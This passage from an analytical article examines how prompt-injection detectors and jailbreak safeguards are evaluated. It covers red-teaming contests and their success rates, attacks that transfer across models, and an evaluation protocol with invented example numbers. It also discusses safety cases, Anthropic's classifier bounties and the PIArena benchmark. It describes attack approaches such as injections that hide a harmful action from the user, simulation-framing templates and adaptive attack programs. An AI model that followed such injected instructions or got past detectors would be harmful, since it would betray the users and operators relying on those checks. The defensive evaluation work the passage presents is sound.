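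The overall rate of 12.7% is higher than the other published figures, probably because Zou and colleagues divide successes by user sessions, and a session can include several attempts. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives only 3.4%. The Decoder reported rates for individual models between 1.5% and 6.7%, and no average of those can reach 12.7%. If 12.7% of sessions produced the 62,000 successes, there were about 490,000 sessions, with an average of three to four attempts each.

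Zou and colleagues then made a benchmark from the winning attacks. They filtered the attacks with a stricter AI judge, kept up to five for each combination of goal and model, and tried the resulting 4,700 on 19 models. One attack per goal achieved 20% to 60% of the goals, depending on the model. Ten per goal achieved nearly all of them on most models, though a few models required up to about 100. The attacks also worked on models that had not been in the contest, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

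These percentages count goals rather than attempts, and every attack in the benchmark had already worked on some model. They therefore apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks, while the 3.4% includes all the failed attempts.

### The 2026 indirect-injection competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results of a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes, 464 entrants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Entrants controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement. They usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one scenario, entrants had to get the agent to mark an urgent email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

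A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final response from 0 to 10 on criteria such as concealment. Most scenarios used both checks. Entrants could try an attack as often as they liked and submit it for judging once they had seen a promising response. After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes, a success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission.

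By model, it ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even 0.5% can be a serious risk for an agent that reads thousands of outside texts a day. If each of 200 independent attempts has a 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The formula is only a rough guide, even for the contest's own data. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5, an average of 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the main results. The formula predicts at least one success in about 30 of the scenarios (80%). Entrants succeeded in only 13, probably because the scenarios differed in difficulty and entrants spread their attempts unevenly.

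The concealment requirement also lowers the rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its response met the criteria in only about 53% of those, giving a success rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the response met the criteria in 23.7% of the attempts where it took the harmful action, so a success rate of 0.5% implies a harmful action in about 2% of attempts. A company deploying the agent would care about the 2%, because an action such as sending money to a stranger does harm even if the agent then tells the user.

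### Why these rates are not a detector's miss rate

Entrants attacked models and agents, and Dziemian and colleagues asked companies to switch off any filters they normally run in front of their models. The contest therefore did not test detectors, and the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 does not imply a 99.5% detection rate.

An attack that a detector misses still has to work on the agent. For an agent protected by a detector,

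success rate per attempt = share of attempts missed × share of missed attempts that work

A detector that never flagged anything would have a miss rate of 100%, but attacks on Opus 4.5 would still succeed only 0.5% of the time. If a detector missed 10% of attempts, and those were as likely to work as the rest, the success rate would fall to 0.05%. Real attackers would adapt their attacks to the detector, so nobody can calculate the success rate against a model with a detector from separate tests of each.

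The attack success rates also don't measure false alarms. A model could do well in such a contest by refusing anything unusual in an email or web page, but it would then fail many legitimate tasks.

A few contests do include detectors, as Nasr and colleagues' did. In LLMail-Inject, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025, Microsoft asked entrants to develop attacks against specific defenses, including a stand-alone injection classifier and a language model acting as a judge (Microsoft, 2024). Such a contest can show whether people can get past a particular detector.

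### What makes the rates too low or too high

Weak attempts lower the success rate. In a contest that Gray Swan held in November 2026, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had a success. Everyone else's messages counted as attempts but added no successes, and beginners had little reason to withhold weak attacks. By contrast, the *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, breaks some ties by success rate. That gives entrants a reason to submit only their best attacks, which would raise the measured rate without any change in the models.

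The 2026 indirect-injection contest also counted unsubmitted attempts as failures, even if the attack had worked. The 2025 contest banned automation, which made its entrants weaker than a real attacker with a good search program.

Other features raise the rates. In the 2026 contest, entrants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to find out or guess much of this, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. They also turned off most models' reasoning mode, which may have made some of them easier to attack. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against coding agents, whose scenarios came from real transcripts, and 4.8% of the time against agents using other tools, many of them simulated. Less realistic scenarios might therefore exaggerate the risk, although the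 attack goals differed too.

Prizes can encourage people to reuse an attack. In a 2025 competition, entrants earned nothing for a second success with the same goal and model, but they could use the same wording on 21 other models and earn credit each time. The rules required each person's examples of wrongly refused requests to be meaningfully different from each other, but didn't require this of attacks.

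In the 2026 contest, the duplicate check removed only exact copies for the same model and scenario. One person made 63 successful attacks, with only small differences, from a single template that presents the situation as a simulation. The template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Successes against each model also accumulated at a roughly constant rate throughout the contest. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) presents this as a sign that more effort always produces more successes. That is true of the count, but reusing a known trick raises the count as much as finding a new weakness.

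The 50 most active entrants, about a ninth of the total, accounted for around 88% of the activity. Attempts by the same person aren't independent, so the published margins of error are too narrow. The 95% confidence interval for tool-using agents runs from 4.68% to 4.96%, which is about what the usual formula gives for 90,000 independent attempts. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relation between the success rate of attacks on a model and the number of people who attacked it, but those people may still have differed in skill from one model to another.

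Automated judges reject some successful attacks and accept some failed ones. The appeals in the 2025 contest probably corrected mainly the wrongful rejections, since entrants had no reason to challenge a wrongful acceptance. In the 2026 contest, Dziemian and colleagues based the passing score on experience from earlier contests and didn't check it against the new data. They also ran each attack only once, and many of the winning attacks failed when they later retried them on the same model.

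The order of the models is therefore more informative than their absolute rates. The order stayed largely stable during the 2026 contest, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in deployment. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, contributed to the analysis. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, CAISI similarly concludes that such comparisons can help users judge the risks of different models, and notes that more capable models were not consistently more secure.

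### Attacks that work on other models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and tried them on all 13 models and two others. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL 235B, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini's rate was about five times its contest rate of 8.5%, mainly because the selection left out failed attempts.

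Attacks tended to transfer from strong models to weak ones. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. CAISI emphasizes the same pattern, which Zou and colleagues saw in 2025.

Dziemian and colleagues think attacks on strong models exploit weaknesses in how language models in general follow instructions. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. Entrants broke Opus 4.5 in only about a third of the scenarios, so the 44 attacks may come mostly from scenarios where every model was easy to break. The entrants who wrote them may also have been the most skilled.

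The source of a test's attacks strongly affects the result. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks had first succeeded against Opus 4.5, compared with 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least half of the 44 worked again on Opus 4.5, making up at least a third of its roughly 67 failures in the retest. Without them, its failure rate would have been at most about 1.7%. A company that tested a strong model only on attacks collected from weaker ones could easily conclude that the strong model was almost unbreakable.

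### Winning attacks as benchmarks

An attack adapted to one defense is static when reused against another. The public dataset in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), for example, contains emails that entrants wrote against particular defenses. Developers can now train detectors on those emails, and a detector evaluated on them is tested only against attacks that the entrants stopped revising in February 2025.

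Gray Swan publicly released the scenarios and judging system from the 2026 contest, but only 95 of the successful attacks, all developed on Qwen. It chose these because they had failed on every closed model, so publishing them carried little risk. A closed model from the contest should therefore get a nearly perfect score on the public attacks, but that score would not be evidence of its security.

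The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI received all the data. Each participating AI company received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and can use those attacks for training. A better score on the same attacks would partly reflect that training, so Gray Swan held back the other attacks and planned new contests every quarter. However, outsiders can't check private data for near-duplicates or wrong labels.

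Another way to keep a test adaptive is to reuse the scenarios with new attacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

On October 20, 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform with a new indirect-injection competition, as Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. The competition had $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and new scenarios appeared every week until November 2. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that all models on the public platform have guardrails. The company tests some models without guardrails in private contests for vetted participants.

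The next contest, held from November 16 to 27, tested newer models. Attack success rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The lowest rate is below the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 in the earlier contest, but this is weak evidence of progress because the two contests had different tasks and entrants and defined an attempt differently. The November contest counted each user message, while the earlier one counted each interaction in which an entrant tried an attack.

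The attackers are changing too. In Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, even the best-protected models usually failed within about a day. The most successful entrant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson says attacking agents takes more technical expertise than attacking chatbots did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. If attack success rates fall in future rounds, the models may have improved, or the contests may have lost some of their best attackers.

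## An evaluation that could support a safety claim

Before choosing a test, a developer has to decide what the result should prove. A company that wants to deploy a detector can't rely on "99% accurate on dataset D" and needs a claim of this form instead:

Until date P, attackers with access A and budget B can make system S do harm H for at most a fraction q of their goals, and S wrongly blocks at most a fraction f of benign inputs.

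S means the whole product, including the main model, the detector, its threshold and the tools the model can use. A covers what attackers can see and which inputs they can write. The claim needs a budget to be testable, because nobody can try every input. Without f, a developer could meet the target by blocking nearly everything. The end date is necessary because attackers learn and companies change their products.

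A safety claim also needs to describe the harm precisely. In *PIArena*, a platform for testing defenses against prompt injection, Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) planted false facts instead of instructions in documents that a model used to answer questions. The attack succeeded 81% of the time both with no defense and with the detector PIGuard. A detector that looks for instructions has nothing to find in such a document, so a claim about injections should state whether it covers false information.

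NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) presents AI 800-3, a statistical guide that addresses part of this problem. The guide distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the score on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, the score across the larger population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy need a wider margin of error because they also depend on which questions were included in the test. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Even generalized accuracy is of little use for predicting how a detector will perform against attackers, because they look for the inputs it misses.

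### The steps in order

The table lists eight steps and the error that each one removes.

| Step | Error it removes |
|---|---|
| 1. Remove duplicates and split the data by group | Credit for recognizing copies of training examples, and margins of error that count one attack many times |
| 2. Hold out whole datasets | Credit for recognizing which dataset a prompt came from |
| 3. Fix the threshold before the test | A threshold that fits chance features of the test data |
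| 4. Measure false alarms on real traffic | Benign test prompts that are easier than what users write |
| 5. Report detection for each attack family, with intervals | Averages that hide a family the detector nearly always misses |
| 6. Attack the full system adaptively, with a stated budget | Attacks that never respond to the defense, and faults outside the detector |
| 7. Invite outside testers | Blind spots that the developers built into their own tests |
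| 8. Monitor the system and retest after changes | Results that describe an older product or older attacks |

Running the steps in this order saves money. The first five need only stored text and can run overnight, while the next two take weeks of human work or large numbers of agent runs. A detector that flags 5% of a company's real email isn't worth attacking until that rate comes down. Evaluators also have to set the threshold before the adaptive attack, because changing it afterward would produce a different defense from the one they tested.

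Goehausen and Sousa show how a company can automate much of the easier part of this evaluation. They test their detector on 12,111 samples from 16 public datasets, using one threshold for all of them and aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 1%. To calculate confidence intervals, they resample the data 10,000 times, keeping the number of attacks and benign prompts from each dataset constant. They also label datasets with fewer than 200 examples as small.

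Their paper shows how easily step 3 can go wrong. They write in one place that they chose the threshold on a validation set separate from the test set, and in another that they chose it on the same held-out predictions they then scored. Only the first method fixes the threshold in advance.

Their control experiment also shows why step 5 uses detection rates rather than a single F1 score. About 73% of their samples are attacks, so a detector that flagged every sample would have an F1 of 84.4%.

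An average success rate across attack goals can also mislead. CAISI recommends reporting each malicious task separately, because making an agent steal a user's files is a much more serious failure than making it send a harmless email. The theft could be the greater risk even if it succeeds less often.

Step 6 calls for testing the full system because some vulnerabilities don't depend on the detector's scores. While testing Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. Testers should also run the same attack with the defense switched off. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a low success rate reflects a strong defense, a model that resists attacks by itself, or a weak attacker.

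### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. A company sells an assistant that reads and sends email, and a detector screens each incoming message. The developer tested the detector on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign prompts from a public dataset. It caught 990 attacks and raised 10 false alarms, for an accuracy of 99%.

The developer first removes near-duplicates and puts all attacks that share a template on the same side of the split. The retrained detector catches 188 of 200 attacks (94%) at a false-positive rate of 1%. Next, the developer holds out whole datasets. These contain 180 attack templates, and the developer tests one attack from each template so that each counts once. The detector catches 148 of these attacks (82%).

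So far, the developer has chosen each threshold on the test data. With a threshold fixed in advance on other data, the detector catches 144 of the 180 attacks (80%).

The developer then runs the detector on 20,000 emails that real customers received. It flags 640, or 3.2%, and a reviewer finds them all harmless. The company had decided to tolerate a false alarm rate of 0.5%, so the developer uses these emails to choose a higher threshold and tests it on 20,000 later emails. The detector raises 96 false alarms, a rate of 0.48% with a 95% interval from 0.39% to 0.59%. The company can claim a rate below 0.6%, but not below 0.5%.

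The new threshold also changes the detection rate, so the developer repeats the test on the 180 templates. The detector now catches 110 (61%).

| Attack family (invented) | Caught | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open commands to ignore earlier instructions | 57 of 60 | 95% | 86% to 99% |
| Translated or encoded instructions | 31 of 60 | 52% | 38% to 65% |
| Instructions worded like office email | 22 of 60 | 37% | 25% to 50% |

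The detector is still good at the attacks that fill public datasets, but it misses most of those that look like ordinary work.

For the adaptive test, the developer defines the harm as sending private mail to an outsider without the user's approval, and writes 60 goals of this kind. An attack program gets 200 attempts per goal. It can send emails and see what the assistant does, but it can't see the detector's scores. It achieves 54 of the 60 goals against an assistant with no defense and 33 against the same assistant with the detector.

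A better detector might not fix this, so the developer adds ordinary code that makes the assistant ask the user before it writes to a new address. Because the first 60 goals influenced the design, the developer writes 60 new ones. The program achieves three of the new goals.

The company then pays 25 outside testers, who work for 600 hours in total. They achieve five of the 60 goals, including the three that the program had achieved. The two new successes go through calendar invitations, which the added code doesn't check. If the developer added that check and deleted the two successes from the results, the claim would describe a system that nobody had tested.

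Five of 60 is 8.3%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 18%. The interval allows for the choice of goals, but not for attackers with more skill or time. If the developer decides to release the assistant as it is, this is a sentence the company could defend:

> In tests completed in October 2026, attackers got version 3.1 of the assistant, with the detector's threshold at 0.97, to send private mail to an outsider for 5 of 60 goals (95% interval 3% to 18%). The attackers could only send messages and watch the assistant's actions, and they used up to 200 automated attempts per goal and 600 hours of work by outside testers. The detector flagged fewer than 0.6% of legitimate emails. This result expires when any part of the system changes, or on January 31, 2027.

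### What official bodies ask for

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from early 2025, comes closest to covering the whole protocol. It concerns safeguards against misuse, meaning measures that stop users from getting harmful help from a model. The institute recommends five steps to developers:

- State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer assumes.
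- List the safeguards, including those that keep people out of the system and those that maintain protection over time.
- Collect evidence that the safeguards are good enough.
- Plan regular reassessments.
- Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify deployment.

A static test counts as evidence under these principles, alongside red-teaming and automated attacks. The institute wants third parties to gather the evidence or assess the developer's. It also sees value in publishing the final justification, redacted if necessary. It expected to update the principles as the field advanced. On October 12, 2026, the AI Security Institute announced that it would work with industry on technical practices for companies that develop the most advanced models.

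US guidance has concentrated on benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until March 31. The draft covers choosing a benchmark for a stated objective, running it, and analyzing and reporting the results. NIST says such tests can't meet every objective and are most useful when an organization is short of time, expertise or money.

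In July 2026, nine countries and the European Union built on this draft with *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network advises evaluators to write down exactly what they want to measure before they run anything, to read test items by hand and to prefer varied ones. If a language model grades the answers, evaluators should compare its grades with human judgments on a representative sample. The network also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to show that their results hold outside the test.

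All of this would improve a detector's benchmark score, but the network's guidance explicitly excludes red-teaming and tests of safeguards, and mostly leaves out agents. A developer could follow every recommendation and still know nothing about steps 6 and 7. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reported in August that NIST had since drafted a broader framework for organizations that want to design their own evaluations.

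### Safety cases

In the last of its five steps, the UK institute asks for an argument as well as results. Engineers call this a safety case. A British defense standard defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the idea to misuse and describes two kinds of safety case. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable of the harm. Once a model is capable of it, the developer needs a control case, which rests on the safeguards and is the only kind in which detector scores matter.

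*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out a control case for an imaginary assistant that, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. It defines novices as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer wants to show that the assistant adds less than a chosen amount of risk.

The developer first gives a red team a list of harmful requests, and the team tries to get the assistant to fulfill them. For each member, the developer records how many requests the assistant has fulfilled after each hour of work. This measures how much effort it takes to get harmful requests fulfilled, rather than the share of attacks detected.

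Constant account bans would interrupt the red team's work, so instead of banning red teamers, the developer tells them when a ban would have happened and adds time to their totals. The added time is based on a different team's measurement of how long it takes to get around a ban.

Clymer and colleagues then convert effort into risk. Suppose a novice makes Q requests a day and needs extra time E(r) to get around the safeguards for r requests. Let p(t) be the probability that the novice has succeeded after t days. Their model assumes that

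p_with safeguards(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without safeguards(r/Q)

In other words, a novice still learns as much from r requests, but the safeguards delay that learning. If 100 requests at five a day take 20 days, and evading the safeguards takes another 30, the novice has the same chance of success on day 50 as they would have had on day 20 with an unprotected assistant.

The yearly risk also depends on how long people keep trying. If there are a attempts a year, a success does damage D, and W is the number of days a novice is willing to spend, then

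risk = a × D × average of p(W)

To find the risk the assistant adds, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without any assistant. If few novices would spend 50 days, the safeguards remove most of that added risk, even though a determined person could still get past them. A safety case of this kind can therefore succeed with imperfect defenses.

The red team keeps working after release and may search the internet for new jailbreaks or buy them, as a novice could. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a jailbreak that defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to reach the limit, so the developer could respond within a month and stay below it.

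They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Several branches of the argument also end in expert judgment, including the number of attempts per year and whether the list of requests is representative. Using cautious estimates throughout would help, but it could also raise alarms about safe systems.

The approach fits threats that develop over weeks. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to apply when a few requests can do serious harm, and prompt injection is often like that. A hijacked email agent can forward a confidential file within seconds, and a developer who responds within a month can't retrieve it. For agents, the safety case would have to rely more on limits that apply before the agent acts, such as the approval step in the worked example.

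### Hours and bounties in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of a developer measuring a detector by the human effort needed to break it. The company trained them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed, and uses them to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its main concern is the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in one of these fields.

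Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation lowered the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% on a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic also says that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype for rewards of up to $15,000, and that none found a universal jailbreak.

A later public challenge ended differently, with four teams passing all eight levels. The prizes were $20,000 for the first person to pass every level with one universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first to do so with several different jailbreaks. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs, reports in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that there were 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000. One of them had used a universal jailbreak, and another had used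 one that was nearly universal. The earlier three thousand hours without a success were evidence about the prototype, but they did not predict how a later version would hold up against new participants.

In May 2025, Anthropic ran another bounty program, this time by invitation so that it could respond quickly to each report (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025).

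By January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues could compare four versions. Testers had to find a single strategy for eight questions about these weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail a model without safeguards would give. An attack that answered more than five of the questions was classed as a high-risk vulnerability. The maximum reward rose from $25,000 to $35,000 over the campaigns. The intervals in the table are calculated from the counts, assuming that every attempt was independent.

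| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts (95% interval) | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 (0.010 to 0.032) | 4 |
| One classifier that sees the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 (0.001 to 0.032) | 1 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 (0.003 to 0.021) | 0 |
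| Probe followed by a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 (0.0001 to 0.028) | 0 |

The newest version had the lowest rate after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, and its one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. But one vulnerability is very little data. If the oldest and newest versions were equally easy to break, a result at least this favorable to the newest would occur about 15% of the time. The true uncertainty is larger, because attempts by the same person resemble each other.

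Test conditions also differed between versions. The versions protected different models, and Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two. It also began giving testers practice questions and the grading criteria. This probably made the testers more effective, in which case the actual improvement is larger than the difference between the rates.

The third row shows that a failure to find attacks is evidence only about attackers like those who tried. Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, so by the rule of three, the success rate for people like them should be below about one in 190,000. But experts outside the program, who were a different kind of attacker, found universal jailbreaks for this version with substantial effort and automated tools.

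Unlike a count of hours, a bounty also gives a rough price for a jailbreak. No attack on the newest version answered all eight questions, so presumably nobody earned the full $35,000. That suggests a universal jailbreak would have taken these testers more than $35,000 worth of effort, which is more than the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case can spend. The inference fails if someone found one and preferred to keep or sell it. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest that developers also watch the black market and buy jailbreaks there if the price drops to what a novice could pay.

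Anthropic also used a grouped split for the fixed data from these campaigns, with each tester as a group. To compare classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues used about 7,000 exchanges written by testers whose work had never entered the training data. The best single probe let through about 1.4% of these attacks. They warn, however, that developers who rely only on synthetic benchmarks can overfit to them, and that regular human testing has to continue.

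### Private test data

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping a benchmark's questions or answers private, because a developer can't overfit to questions it has never seen. In July 2026, NIST began a program called AITE, which tests models on data their developers can't see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The program starts with models that process images as well as text, so it doesn't yet test attack detectors.

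Keeping a test set private also hides its mistakes. HiddenLayer, Fomin and other researchers found mislabeled attacks, duplicates and shortcuts in public datasets only because they could download the data. If a security company announces a score of 99% on its private test set, a buyer can't tell whether the set has 5,000 different attacks or 50 templates with 100 variations each.

The strongest arrangement is probably a private test owned by someone other than the developer. The owner could publish the number of templates, the results of a label audit and a sample of retired questions. The owner would also have to limit how often developers can submit a detector, because each score reveals a little about the test data. A company that submits 50 versions and advertises the best one has used the test set to choose its detector, even if it never saw the data.

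### PIArena and the cost of comparison

Adaptive tests are harder to share than datasets. If two teams attack two defenses with different skills, budgets and goals, nobody can compare their results, as the changes between Anthropic's campaigns show. Adaptive tests are also expensive, and the international network regards it as an open question whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice.

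Geng and colleagues built PIArena to lower both barriers. Once researchers add a defense to the platform, they can combine it with any of the platform's attacks and datasets. The main experiment uses 13 datasets, which range from short questions to long reports and code. The platform inserts one of four kinds of malicious task into each text. Examples include adding a phishing link and falsely telling users that their subscription has expired.

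The adaptive attacker is a program that sees only the defended system's responses. It uses a small language model to write several versions of each injection. If they all fail, the small model revises them based on whether the defense blocked the text or the main model ignored it. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. The task score measures how well the system does its normal work when there is no attack.

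| Defense | Task score, no attack | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 72% | 99% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 72% | 22% | 79% |
| Prompt Guard (detector) | 66% | 25% | 92% |
| DataSentinel (detector) | 55% | 12% | 45% |
| AttentionTracker (detector) | 15% | 0% | 1% |
| PISanitizer | 74% | 4% | 86% |
| PromptArmor | 74% | 58% | 92% |
| DataFilter | 63% | 22% | 58% |
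| SecAlign++ | 58% | 7% | 21% |

PISanitizer, which tries to remove injected instructions from the text, looked almost perfect against the fixed attack and did not reduce the system's usefulness. However, the adaptive attack still succeeded 86% of the time. AttentionTracker stopped nearly every attack, but it also blocked most harmless texts, so the system could hardly do its job.

The platform also shows that some benchmarks are easy. On SEP, an older one, attacks succeeded 72% of the time without a defense and never with PIGuard or Prompt Guard. A developer who tested only on SEP would have had no reason to test these defenses further.

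These results don't rank the detectors fairly, because Geng and colleagues ran every defense at its default settings. PIGuard and DataSentinel therefore had different false-positive rates, and some of DataSentinel's advantage against the adaptive attack comes from blocking more inputs overall, including benign ones. Setting each detector's threshold to give the same false-positive rate on the same benign texts would fix this. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that their datasets may not fully reflect real use.

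Using one attack program for every defense makes the comparison repeatable, but a defense may happen to resist that program and not others. The adaptive attack succeeded 21% of the time against SecAlign++, but Nasr and colleagues' search beat a related defense, Meta SecAlign, in nearly every scenario. A success rate from PIArena is therefore best read as a minimum for what attackers can achieve. That minimum will become less informative as developers train their defenses against the program, unless researchers keep adding new attacks, which the platform allows.
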